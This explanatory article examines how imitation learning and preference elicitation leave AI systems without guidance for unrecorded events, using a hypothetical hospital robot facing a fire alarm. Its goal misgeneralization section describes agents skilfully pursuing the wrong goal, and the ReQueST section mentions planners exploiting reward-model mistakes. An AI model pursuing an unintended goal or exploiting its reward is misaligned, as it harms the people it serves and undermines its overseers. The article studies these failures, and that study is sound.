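# How to tell an AI what to do in situations its demonstrations never showed

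## Situations that demonstrations do not cover

Imitation learning trains an AI system by example. A computer records what a person sees and does while performing a task, and a training program then adjusts a model until its actions match the person's. The method suits skills that people can show more easily than they can describe, such as how firmly to grip a wet cup (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, *Physical AI*, 2026). But the recordings include only the situations that came up while someone was recording. The system will meet others in use, and somebody has to decide what it should do in them and find a way to tell it.

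Suppose engineers train a hospital delivery robot on 500 recorded runs in which a skilled operator steers it from the kitchen or the pharmacy to a ward and back. The fire alarm never sounds during these runs. If it ever sounds, the hospital wants the robot to stop its delivery, clear the corridor and stay out of the lift, but nothing in the runs conveys this.

Each recorded run is a *demonstration*. The engineers hope to use the demonstrations to get a *policy*, a rule that gives an action (or probabilities over actions) for every situation the robot could be in, including those it will probably never meet. An alarm during a delivery is an *unobserved branch*, a course of events that could occur in use but is absent from the demonstrations. The part of the intended policy that deals with the alarm is a *contingency plan*.

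The robot is made up, but hospitals do face the problem. UNC Health Care's *The TUG robots are coming* (2018) announces a fleet of 18 delivery robots that can open doors and call lifts, but staff must move them out of exit passageways when the alarm goes off. California wants the robots to manage this themselves. *Automated Guided Vehicle Systems (AGVS)* (2020), from the state's hospital building regulator, the Office of Statewide Health Planning and Development, requires a hospital to submit a plan showing, among other things, how the robots will get to a holding room during an alarm and whether any that are in a lift will stay there or leave. Timmins (2023) presented the same requirements to architects and hospitals in *Robots & Robotics in Hospitals*.

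### Many policies fit the same recordings

Suppose one policy keeps delivering when an alarm sounds, another clears the corridor, and a third heads for the nearest lift. All three choose the operator's action every time in the 500 recorded runs, so no test on the recordings can tell them apart. If the robot could be in any of ten distinguishable situations when the alarm sounds (in a corridor, at a fire door, inside a lift and so on), and has four possible actions in each, then $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, different policies agree on every recorded run, and the hospital would be happy with very few of them.

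In game theory, *Extensive Games and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2001) defines a strategy as a function that gives a player's action after every history at which it is that player's turn, even histories that cannot arise if the player follows the strategy. In its example, the first player chooses A or B, and B ends the game. After A, the second player may choose C, and then the first player must choose E or F. Choosing B and planning to choose E if given that choice is therefore a different strategy from choosing B and planning to choose F, although the game ends at B either way. A demonstration records only the play, so it does not give the engineers the full strategy they need.

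The training procedure shows where the gap comes from. The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning on the demonstrations. In the usual version, as Gao and colleagues set it out, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(h,g,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid h, g)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, $h$ is what the robot has observed so far, $g$ is the task, $a$ is the operator's action, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid h, g)$ is the probability that the policy gives to that action. The average runs over $\mathcal{D}$ and nothing else, so no term in it concerns an alarm. In a very simple model, where the alarm is a single input that reads 0 in silence and 1 when it sounds, the effect is stark. The input is 0 in every example, so changing its weight never changes the loss, and the weight ends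 training at whatever random number it started from. Engineers can add a rule that shrinks idle weights towards zero. Then the robot ignores the alarm, which is also a policy that nobody chose.

Experiments on larger models confirm this. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) uses 100 copies of the language model BERT that McCoy and colleagues had trained further on one dataset, changing only the random seed. The copies scored about the same on data like the training data, but their accuracy varied widely on sentence pairs where a shortcut based on shared words fails. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) shows that models in medical imaging, clinical risk prediction, genomics and other fields can also behave very differently in deployment even when they look interchangeable on held-out data from the training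 domain. These models were classifiers, small by current standards, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a modern robot, but the reason for it does.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) proves that a learner can do no better than act arbitrarily in states it has no information about, but the proof assumes that each state is a separate entry in a table and resembles no other. Real learners have some knowledge to extrapolate from. A robot built on a model already trained on text and images has learned a good deal about fire alarms, and it might well pull over without being taught to. It cannot have learned from that training which room this hospital uses as a holding room, or what the local fire authority agreed about the lifts. Even its general knowledge may fall short, since according to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned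 Robot Policies* (2026), the most capable manipulation policies, which engineers adapt from such pretrained models, still cover only a small fraction of the behaviours that general use would require.

### How much 500 runs leave out

Suppose the alarm sounds in 1 run in 1,000. The chance that the engineers' 500 recorded runs include no example of it is $0.999^{500}$, or about 61%. The chance of exactly one example is about 30%, and the chance of two or more is 9%.

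There could be four more conditions, just as rare and independent of one another: a broken lift, a chemical spill, a patient collapsed in the corridor, and a power cut. Each has a 39% chance of appearing somewhere in the recordings. The chance that all five conditions appear is $0.39^5$, a little under 1%, so the chance that at least one is missing is about 99%. On average, about three of the five will be missing.

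Recording more runs helps, but slowly. The operator would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of recording the alarm at least once, and about 4,600 to have the same chance of recording all five conditions. Far more than five things go wrong in a real hospital. With 100 conditions this rare, 500 runs would leave about 61 unrecorded, and roughly 6% of later runs would involve at least one of those 61. Rajaraman and colleagues base their error bounds on this chance that a run reaches a situation that was not recorded.

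Assuming that the runs are independent overstates how much the recordings show about the hospital. If the operator made all 500 runs in one wing in one month, they are worth far fewer than 500 independent samples. Gao and colleagues similarly conclude from a study of robot data collection by Lin and colleagues that, once further repetitions stop helping, it is better to record under new conditions than to record the same ones again.

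Rare events also cluster once a system is in use. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a Saturday power failure that cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis were designed to treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops, and they got through more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars also sometimes asked for a confirmation check before proceeding. These checks had worked in smaller outages, but with signals dark across the city, the requests piled up, the replies came late, and waiting cars added to the congestion until Waymo paused the service. A hospital should expect the same problem, since a fire alarm reaches every robot in the building at once.

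### Branches the learner causes and branches the world causes

The robot can also get itself into situations that no demonstration contains. Suppose it drifts slightly further left than the operator ever let it. The camera view is now slightly unfamiliar, so the robot's next action is slightly worse and it drifts further. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from self-driving. In recordings of human drivers, a car that was braking a moment ago is nearly always still braking now, so a model learns to predict the current action from the previous one. If the model then brakes once by mistake while driving, that action becomes its next input and it keeps braking.

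This happens to language models that work as agents, taking one step after another. It cannot happen to a program that sorts photographs, because its mistakes don't affect which photograph comes next. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) describes a student model that trains only on situations its teacher got into but, in use, has to deal with the ones it gets into itself. A difference between the situations a learner trained on and those it meets in use is called *covariate shift*.

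A fire alarm is different because it sounds whatever the robot does. In Osborne and Rubinstein's terms, it is a chance move, one made by nature rather than by any player. One can usually tell the two kinds of situation apart by asking whether they would still have occurred with the operator at the controls, as the alarm would have but the drift to the left would not. Some cases fall in between. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) points out that the same action in what looks like the same state can turn out differently, as when a wheel slips on a wet floor. The slip is then caused by the environment, but whether it leads to anything worse depends on the learner's skill.

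The distinction matters because a well-known remedy, DAgger, mainly covers situations that the learner causes. Engineers let the robot drive, collect the situations it gets into, and ask the expert what it should have done in each. These runs soon include the drift, because the robot's own driving causes it, but they include the alarm only if it happens to sound during one of them. After 500 more runs, there is still a 37% chance that no alarm has sounded in any of the 1,000 runs so far.

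Collecting more demonstrations does not help with some situations. Suppose the engineers record only by day, and the hospital locks half its corridors at night. More daytime recording might eventually capture the alarm, but it would never show the locked corridors. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) states formally that if some conditions of use lie wholly outside those in which the expert acted, the expert's policy for them is not identifiable from the expert's data, however much of it there is.

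### Asking and telling

Two other families of methods work even if the event has never occurred. *Preference elicitation* uses people's ratings, comparisons or answers, instead of their actions, to learn what they want. The hospital's fire officer might watch two simulated robots, one waiting in a side room and one halted in a doorway, and judge which is better. Engineers can use many such judgements to train a *reward model*, a learned function that predicts how a person would score a behaviour, and then train the robot to score well. A question about a situation that has not occurred is called a *hypothetical query*.

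*Instruction following* is a model's ability to act on directions given in language. If someone writes "if the fire alarm sounds, clear the corridor and keep out of the lift", the model must retain that instruction through weeks of routine deliveries and follow it when the alarm sounds. Instructions are attractive because a sentence takes seconds to write, far less time than recording 3,000 runs.

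### Where a contingency plan can fail

Whatever the method, the person must decide what they want in the unseen case (*specification*), and the learner must acquire that conditional rule (*transfer*), then recognize the case when it arises and apply the rule (*triggering*).

Specifying what a robot should do in a fire is harder than the hospital's one-line plan suggests, because people do not yet know what they want in cases they have not considered. A loaded cart can weigh more than 1,000 pounds, and a robot that simply obeys "stop" may leave one blocking an exit corridor. The California regulator therefore wants robots to stop for a moment and then proceed to a holding room. But if the fire is in the robot's own cart, the regulator wants the robot to stop traveling, presumably so that it does not carry the fire through the building.

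Transfer can fail even when the person is clear. If the single recorded alarm sounded outside the linen store, the robot may learn a rule about the linen store. Triggering can fail even when the other two steps succeed. For instance, the robot may have the right rule, but its microphone may not pick up the alarm over the noise of the kitchen. If each of the three steps independently succeeds nine times in ten, the robot responds correctly to only 73% of alarms.

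These failures look alike from the outside. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports that several Waymo cars caused traffic jams during a November storm because they could not navigate flooded streets. A driver stuck behind one of them could not tell whether its engineers had never decided what it should do in a flood, had decided but failed to train it to do that, or had trained it but given it no reliable way to judge the water's depth. More training would be wasted effort in the first case and possibly in the third.

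A contingency plan can also fail in two ways. A *miss* is a failure to act on the plan when its condition holds. A *false alarm* is acting on the plan when its condition does not hold. Here, that means the robot abandons its delivery when no alarm is sounding, whether or not there is a fire. Overall accuracy does not show how often either error occurs. A robot that never responds to the alarm misses every one but still behaves correctly in 999 runs out of 1,000.

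Because alarms are rare, even a robot with a low error rate can react needlessly far more often than it reacts correctly. Suppose the robot misses 1% of alarms and reacts needlessly in 1% of ordinary runs. Over 100,000 runs there will be 100 alarms, and it will respond to 99 of them. It will also abandon 999 ordinary deliveries, about ten for every justified response, and staff who have watched it do that for a month may well switch the function off. The hospital should decide how many late lunches it will accept in exchange for one clear exit, and the specification should include that decision.

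## Imitating an expert, and asking the expert about new states

In behavioural cloning, one mistake can do more harm than it seems to, because a robot that has strayed from its operator's path is more likely to make another.

### How mistakes add up

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard worst case. Suppose a run has $T$ steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the robot's policy $\pi$ disagrees with the expert's policy $\pi^*$ in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the states that the expert visits. If $J$ is the expected total cost of a run, then

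$$J(\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

The square appears because the robot has $T$ chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps.

Suppose a delivery takes ten minutes, the robot chooses an action every second, and it errs once in 10,000 steps. Then $T$ is 600 and $\epsilon$ is 0.0001. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the robot would take 0.06 wrong steps per delivery on average. The bound allows 36. A robot that never recovers from its first mistake would average about 18, with no wrong steps in 94% of deliveries and an average of about 300 in the rest. Doubling the length of the route would roughly quadruple this robot's overall average.

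More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. Ross and colleagues had a person steer a kart round a video-game track that floats in space, and trained a simple controller to copy the steering. The controller fell off the track as often after training on 20 laps as after training on a few, because the person's laps were much alike and did not show how to get back from the edge. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles while still some distance away. The learner often got stuck right up against an obstacle, where it had never seen the expert jump.

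For years the $T^2$ bound was the main theoretical argument against behavioural cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that it is too pessimistic about the usual way of training, which minimises the logarithmic loss given earlier. If $J$ now stands for expected reward instead of cost, their bound for an expert who always does the same thing in the same state is

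$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}) \lesssim \frac{R\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy, $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner could choose from, and $R$ is the most reward that a run can earn. The sign $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant. The older argument estimates an error rate per step and then multiplies. Foster and colleagues instead limit the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in the run, and one departure cannot lose more than $R$.

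If the hospital scores a run only by whether lunch arrives, $R$ stays the same however long the route is, so the loss doesn't depend on the route's length. If it scores every step, $R$ equals $T$ and the loss grows in proportion to $T$. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs did not make the learner worse relative to the expert.

The result requires that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly and that it uses the same parameters at every step instead of a separate policy for each. Human operators also don't always do the same thing in the same state. For an expert who varies like this, Foster and colleagues prove that the $T^2$ can return when every step is scored, unless mistakes are easy to recover from.

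None of this helps much with the fire alarm, because the bound concerns average performance across runs. If the alarm sounds in 1 run in 1,000, a robot that gets every alarm wrong loses at most 0.1% of the available reward. With 500 demonstrations, and ignoring its constant factor, the bound allows a loss that large even if the learner has only two policies to choose from.

### Inferring what the expert wants

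Engineers can also try to copy the operator's aims. *Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function, which scores states and actions, that would make the demonstrated behaviour the best choice. The robot then practises by trial and error until it scores well. A robot that has learned that reaching the ward earns points can work its way back from an unfamiliar position. *How to Guide Your Learner* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that methods of this family reduce the growth in error from $T^2$ to $T$, but that they need practice in the environment, are very sensitive to their settings and often fail to converge.

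They also share the problem that many policies fit the same recordings, because many rewards fit those recordings too. Suppose reward A gives 10 points for a delivery and subtracts 1 point per minute of travel. Reward B does the same, but subtracts another 20 points for each minute the robot spends in a corridor while an alarm is sounding. A and B give identical scores to all 500 recorded runs, and to any other run without an alarm.

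Now the alarm sounds when the robot is five minutes from the ward and one minute from a holding room. Under A, carrying on earns $10 - 5 = 5$ points and pulling into the holding room earns $-1$, so the robot carries on. Under B, carrying on earns $5 - 100 = -95$ and pulling in earns $-1 - 20 = -21$, so it pulls in. More recordings without an alarm would never show which reward is correct. An engineer who breaks the tie by choosing the simpler reward would pick A, and the robot would keep delivering lunch during a fire.

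### Pursuing the wrong goal well

Giving a learner the true reward does not determine what it will do in situations it never saw in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. The agent was trained by reinforcement learning, so it had no expert to copy and no reward to infer. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, avoiding enemies and obstacles as competently as before.

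They call this *goal misgeneralization* and distinguish it from a loss of ability. During a fire, a robot that loses its abilities might stall in a corridor, while a robot with the wrong goal would steer skilfully around the evacuating patients and call the next lift.

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, which suggests that a contingency plan may not need many examples. But 2% of 500 runs is 10 runs with an alarm. An alarm that sounds once in 1,000 runs would give the engineers half an example on average, so they would have to set it off themselves.

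Without such examples, the outcome depends on what is easy for the network to learn. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although it had never received more reward for following colour than for following shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied over 100 training sequences in similar mazes, but found that shape usually mattered more than colour.

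Their agents behaved fairly consistently, though. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent. For about 90% of held-out pairs of objects, these scores correctly predicted which one the agent would reach more often. Brown and Young could also predict much of this behaviour from the agents' training history. Goals from an early stage of training often persisted after a later stage with a different goal, so a hospital that retrains a robot on a new alarm procedure should check that it no longer follows the old one. The agents were small networks in toy mazes, and their particular preferences probably don't carry over to a delivery robot.

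### Robots trained on demonstrations

Tests of imitation-trained robots have found similar faults. Most of the recent tests are of vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements. These models are often tested on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's standard test repeats the training tasks with barely visible changes in where things start. Models that scored over 90% on it mostly failed when the researchers moved the objects further or altered the task. After the objects moved, π0.5, the strongest of the three models tested, still scored 38% on one group of tasks, while the other two scored 0%.

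One of their trials resembles the fire alarm problem. They removed the salad dressing, a situation no demonstration covered, and the robot reached for the usual spot and closed its gripper on air. When they put a can of alphabet soup there, the robot picked it up. It made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters.

*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) finds that robots pick up misleading cues when engineers combine datasets that each vary little but differ a lot from one another. If all the recordings from the east wing show lunches in bright corridors, and all those from the west wing show medicines in dim ones, a robot may learn to use the light as its cue.

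Newer models do much better. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varies the camera position, the robot's starting pose, the wording, the lighting and several other conditions. It found that OpenVLA, an early model, succeeded 15.6% of the time and an improved version 69.6%. By October 2026, *ΔWAM* (2026) had reported 87.8% on the same variations, against 98.2% on the original tasks. *RoboSeed* (2026) reported 80% for a different model that had no extra training for the variations, against about 97% on the original tasks. When the camera moved, these two models still succeeded only 61% and 66% of the time.

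Harder disturbances still lower scores substantially. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models under 22 disturbances, including blurred images, delayed commands and irrelevant text in the instruction. The models' average success rates fell from between 79% and 97% to between 40% and 63%. Even the mildest irrelevant text reduced two of the models to almost no successes, while the other five kept at least about 60% of their usual success rate. On a separate set of simulated tasks, *X2Real* (2026) found that one model's success rate fell from 53.9% to 34.3% when the scenes varied beyond its training conditions.

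One possible explanation is that developers have tuned their models to the particular examples in a popular test. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) gives evidence against this for at least three models, whose scores changed by less than one percentage point on 10,000 new starting positions from the same generator. But on another benchmark, one model's rate of completing five tasks in a row fell from 709 attempts in 1,000 to 459 when the starting poses were redrawn. The models seem to handle new examples of familiar conditions better than new conditions.

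Nearly all these tests keep the correct response the same. For example, the salad dressing belongs in the basket whatever the lighting. A fire alarm changes what the robot should do, so a robot could pass every variation in LIBERO-Plus and still fail to clear the corridor when an alarm sounds.

### DAgger, step by step

DAgger is short for "dataset aggregation". Ross and colleagues introduced it in the 2011 paper, and for the hospital robot it would go like this:

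1. The operator records some demonstrations, and the engineers train a first policy on them.
2. The robot drives with that policy, and the engineers save the states it reaches, including the ones it reaches by mistake.
3. For each saved state, the operator gives the action that they would have taken there.
4. The engineers add these answers to all the earlier data and retrain the policy on the whole pool.
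5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep whichever policy does best in validation.

In early rounds the operator can also control the robot for some of the steps, so that a poor policy doesn't leave it stuck against a wall for the whole run. Pooling the data helps the robot learn to recover from a drift without forgetting how to drive normally.

The result is a different bound:

$$J(\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

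Here $\epsilon$ is the policy's error rate in the states it reaches itself, and $J$ is again a cost. The *recoverability*, $u$, is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the run if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the operator can always undo a mistake with five extra steps, $u$ is 5. The earlier example then gives $5 \times 600 \times 0.0001 = 0.3$ extra wrong steps per delivery, whereas behavioural cloning could have 36.

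But DAgger's guarantee is weakest for the mistakes that a hospital would most like to prevent. Suppose the robot rolls into a lift during a fire and the doors close. Even the best operator can't drive it out, so $u$ could be as large as $T$, and the bound is back at 36. Liu and colleagues make the same objection for risky settings in general.

The error rate may also be higher than in behavioural cloning, because the robot's own mistakes take it into states that are harder to deal with. Still, DAgger worked well in the games. With one lap of data per round, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. Mario learned to free himself after getting stuck on obstacles, and got about 3,000 units through stages that averaged between 4,200 and 4,300 units.

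Foster and colleagues prove that asking the expert during training, as DAgger does, cannot improve on behavioural cloning with the logarithmic loss without further assumptions about the policies involved. They also think that DAgger's practical benefits are probably real and that existing theory is too coarse to capture them. The argument for DAgger must therefore depend on experimental evidence and the quality of the expert's answers.

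### Can people say what they would have done?

In the Mario experiment, the expert was a program that could simulate the exact consequences of every action. People can't do this, and in DAgger they have to judge an action without seeing its results. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues tested how much this matters with ten students at Berkeley in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (2016).

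Each student trained two policies for a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. Both policies started from 20 demonstrations that the student gave with a game controller. For one policy, the student gave 40 more demonstrations. For the other, the student watched half-speed videos of 40 runs by the robot and used a mouse to mark what it should have done. The policies trained entirely on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, and those trained partly on corrections about 40%.

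The researchers then asked five of the students to drive the arm and afterwards to reproduce their own commands in the labelling interface. The correlation between the two sets of commands was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for moving the arm in and out, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. In the terms used earlier, this is a failure of specification, because the students knew how to do the task but their answers did not accurately record what they did.

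The evidence is limited to ten students and one task, and using a mouse may explain some of the gap. Besides bad answers, another problem was that the robot's mistakes required complicated recoveries, such as backing away from the cluster. The corrected policies also had larger errors on data they had not seen.

Laskey and colleagues also describe how corrections can leave a bad decision in place. For example, a racing car might take a muddy track instead of the paved road. The expert objects once, at the fork, but then agrees with most of what the car does on the mud. If the policy is too simple to treat the two roads differently, this agreement can outweigh the single objection, and the car keeps taking the muddy track. The researchers prove that in some such cases DAgger may settle on the wrong policy even with unlimited data, while plain demonstrations lead to the right one. In their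 simulations, DAgger helped when the policy was a simple linear model but made little difference when the policy was flexible enough to copy the expert.

### Keeping the expert in control

Engineers can avoid the labelling problem by disturbing the robot while the operator is driving. Software adds small random errors to the operator's commands, so the robot might veer a little to the left before the operator steers it back. The engineers train the robot on the operator's commands, without the added errors. The recordings then contain drifts and recoveries, and the operator sees the effect of every correction. The engineers have to estimate what errors the trained robot will make and add similar ones. Errors that are too small won't cover the robot's real mistakes, while errors that are too large will make it hard for the operator to finish a delivery and may cause the robot to hit someone.

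Another way is to let the robot act and have the operator take over when necessary. Liu and colleagues divide these methods by who decides when the operator takes over. In "human-gated" methods, the operator watches and chooses when to step in, which depends on the operator's attention and is hard to make consistent. In "agent-gated" methods, the robot asks for help when a state seems unfamiliar or risky, but engineers have mostly set the thresholds for asking by intuition.

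Liu and colleagues propose a rule with a guarantee. The expert takes over whenever the robot's next action would lose more than a threshold $p$ in expected reward compared with the expert's. If that happens in a fraction $\delta$ of steps, the total loss is at most

$$pT + \delta\epsilon T^2$$

With a threshold of 0.001 and takeovers in 2% of steps, the running example gives $0.6 + 0.72 = 1.32$, compared with 36 for behavioural cloning. A higher threshold saves the expert's time but lets more small mistakes through. Setting it to zero puts the expert in charge of the whole run and brings back the $T^2\epsilon$ bound. The method reached nearly expert performance in a driving simulator and in Atari games, with less help from the expert than earlier methods needed. A hospital would still need to estimate how much harm an action is about to do, and that estimate could be badly wrong for an action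 nobody has tried during a fire.

### Language models as students and teachers

If the expert is another AI model, it can label thousands of states without getting tired, and it doesn't need to feel the controls to choose an action. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* applies the method to agents that fix software bugs. The teacher was a 30-billion-parameter model specialised in code. The students, two small language models with about 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, trained on 2,338 real programming tasks.

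At each turn, the training program picked at random whether to carry out the student's action or the teacher's. Either way, the student trained on the teacher's action. The program used the teacher's action less often as training went on. This gave the student some successful runs to learn from at the start, when it would have got lost by itself, and more of its own mistakes to learn from later.

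The researchers tested the agents on 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software bugs. The smaller student solved 11.2% before training, 22.9% after imitating the teacher's successful runs, and 27.3% after DAgger. The larger student solved 7.7%, 23.4% and 29.8% at the same stages. A competing method, in which the student always acts and the teacher scores its output, reached 23.4% with the smaller student and 26.2% with the larger. DAgger's lead over plain imitation in the smaller student is about 20 tasks, which might partly be luck, but its lead in the larger student was bigger. Much stronger coding agents exist, so the comparison between training methods is more informative than the scores.

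The study also measured covariate shift directly, by comparing the student's predictions with the teacher's in situations the student had reached by its own actions. With plain imitation, the average difference fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to about 0.126 as training continued, while with DAgger it stayed near 0.10. Students trained with DAgger also submitted fewer patches with syntax or runtime errors than those trained by imitation. This is good evidence that DAgger still helps modern models handle problems caused by their own mistakes, at least when the teacher is consistent and always available.

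### The alarm that never sounds

In DAgger, the expert labels only the states that the learner reaches, so if an alarm never sounds during training, the expert never labels the correct response to it. Random steering errors don't set off alarms either.

Agent-gated takeover partly solves this problem, because a robot that detects an unfamiliar noise could stop and ask for help. But it would be asking during a fire, at the same time as every other robot in the building, much as Waymo's cars all asked for help at once when the traffic signals went out.

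The operator could have dealt with the question on the first day or passed it to the fire officer, but nothing in DAgger prompts anyone to raise it.

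## Asking people to judge hypothetical behaviour

Engineers can show the fire officer an imaginary run in which the alarm sounds and ask how good the robot's behaviour would be.

### From judgements to a reward model

The officer could mark each moment of a clip as good, neutral or unsafe, and the reward model would learn to predict the marks. If the officer picks the better of two clips instead, the reward model gives a score $\hat{r}$ to each state $s$ and action $a$, and a standard formula turns the scores into a prediction of the officer's choice. As Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, set it out, the probability that the officer prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

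$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{\exp\sum_t \hat{r}(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t \hat{r}(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp\sum_t \hat{r}(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

If the scores in clip 1 add up to 3 and those in clip 2 add up to 1, the predicted probability that the officer picks clip 1 is 88%. If the officer then picks clip 2, training lowers clip 1's total and raises clip 2's.

Only the difference between the totals matters, so judgements of ordinary deliveries cannot show what to do in a fire. Rewards A and B from the previous section differ only during an alarm. They predict the same answer to every comparison of lunch deliveries, so no number of these comparisons would favour one over the other.

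### The trolley problem as a query

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the trolley problem. A train is heading towards some people, and its driver can let it continue or divert it to another track where there may be other people. A consequentialist driver chooses the track with fewer people. A deontologist driver, in the sense used here, will not divert the train towards someone who would otherwise have been safe.

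| People on the current track | People on the other track | Consequentialist | Deontologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | continue | continue |
| 3 | 0 | divert | divert |
| 1 | 3 | continue | continue |
| 3 | 1 | divert | continue |

A learner could find out which kind of driver it is learning from by asking one question about the last row. If the first three rows are the common ones, it could otherwise collect labels for years without finding out.

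A hospital has cases like this too. Suppose one fire officer thinks a robot must always clear the corridor during an alarm, and another thinks a robot carrying blood to an operating theatre should finish its trip. They agree about every run without an alarm, and they agree that a robot carrying lunch should clear the corridor when the alarm sounds. If 1 run in 100 carries blood and the alarm sounds in 1 run in 1,000, they disagree about 1 run in 100,000. Such a run might not happen for years, but it can be described to both officers in a minute.

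### ReQueST, step by step

Reddy and colleagues built a method called ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization") that looks for such cases automatically. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, which can be recorded from a real run or imaginary.

First, the engineers train a model of the environment on recordings of movement through it. The recordings need no ratings and do not have to show the task. The trained model predicts which state follows from a given state and action, and estimates how likely any whole trajectory is.

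A search program then uses this model to construct imaginary trajectories that would be informative to ask about. A person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. The engineers retrain the reward model on all the labels so far, and the search begins again with the improved model. The person can stop when the highest-scoring behaviour really is good, the lowest-scoring behaviour really is bad, and the remaining uncertain cases are hard for a person too.

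The reward model is a group of networks, four in these experiments, that start from different random settings. Each network gives a probability to each label, and the program averages these probabilities across the networks and converts the result into a score. In one experiment, a good step was worth 1, a neutral step 0 and an unsafe step −10. A step that was 90% likely to be good and 10% likely to be unsafe therefore scored $0.9 - 1.0 = -0.1$, slightly worse than a neutral step.

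Finally, the engineers deploy a planner. It uses the environment model to predict the results of possible action sequences, scores those results with the reward model, takes the first action of the best sequence, and plans again.

### What the search looks for

The search picks the trajectory $\tau$ that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p_\phi(\tau)$$

Here $J(\tau)$ measures how useful a label for $\tau$ would be, $p_\phi(\tau)$ is the probability that the environment model gives to $\tau$, and $\lambda$ sets how much realism counts. Ideally $J$ would be the improvement in the robot's later performance, but nobody can calculate that for a realistic environment. ReQueST uses four substitutes and generates a separate trajectory for each:

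- $J_u$ is high where the networks disagree with one another.
- $J_+$ is the total predicted reward. It finds behaviour that the reward model scores highly, perhaps by mistake, before a planner can exploit the mistake.
- $J_-$ is the same total with its sign reversed, and it finds more examples of unsafe behaviour.
- $J_n$ is high for trajectories far from any that the person has already labelled.

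$J_u$ measures how much the networks disagree, not how unsure each one is. Suppose two networks give a 90% probability that stopping in a doorway is unsafe, and the other two give 10%. The average distance (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between each network's prediction and the group's average prediction is then 0.37. If all four give 50%, it is zero. It is also zero if all four confidently make the same wrong prediction, which is one reason to search for high predicted rewards as well.

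If $\lambda$ is too small, the search can produce unrealistic trajectories. The fire officer might see a robot halfway through a wall and not know how to answer. If $\lambda$ is too large, the search produces only ordinary deliveries.

For a rare event, even a small $\lambda$ can be too large. A trajectory 1,000 times less likely than an ordinary one loses $6.9\lambda$ in the formula. With four networks and three labels, $J_u$ cannot exceed about 1.04, so a search guided by disagreement can choose the rare trajectory over an ordinary one only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.15. If the recordings contained no alarms, the environment model may give alarms almost no probability, so that any useful value of $\lambda$ excludes them.

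The best value of $\lambda$ varied across experiments. An intermediate value worked best for classifying images of handwritten digits, and zero worked in a simple navigation task. In a car-racing video game, the search produced incomprehensible clips even with a high $\lambda$. The researchers got the best results there by starting each clip from a real state and requiring every later state to follow from the environment model's predictions.

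### Results in two dimensions

In the navigation task, an agent had to reach a goal in the lower left of a square map and avoid a trap in the upper right. It trained from the lower left corner, where it rarely came near the trap, but was tested from the upper right. Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two baselines in which people judged only states the agent actually reached in training, either by pursuing the reward learned so far or by moving at random.

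ReQueST's reward model detected all of the unsafe states and its agent never entered the trap, whereas the baselines detected none and their agents failed 75% of the time. Early on, ReQueST's reward model had wrongly extrapolated high rewards for going further up and to the right. Because ReQueST searched for hypothetical behaviour with high predicted rewards, its questions covered behaviour in that corner, and the answers corrected the mistake.

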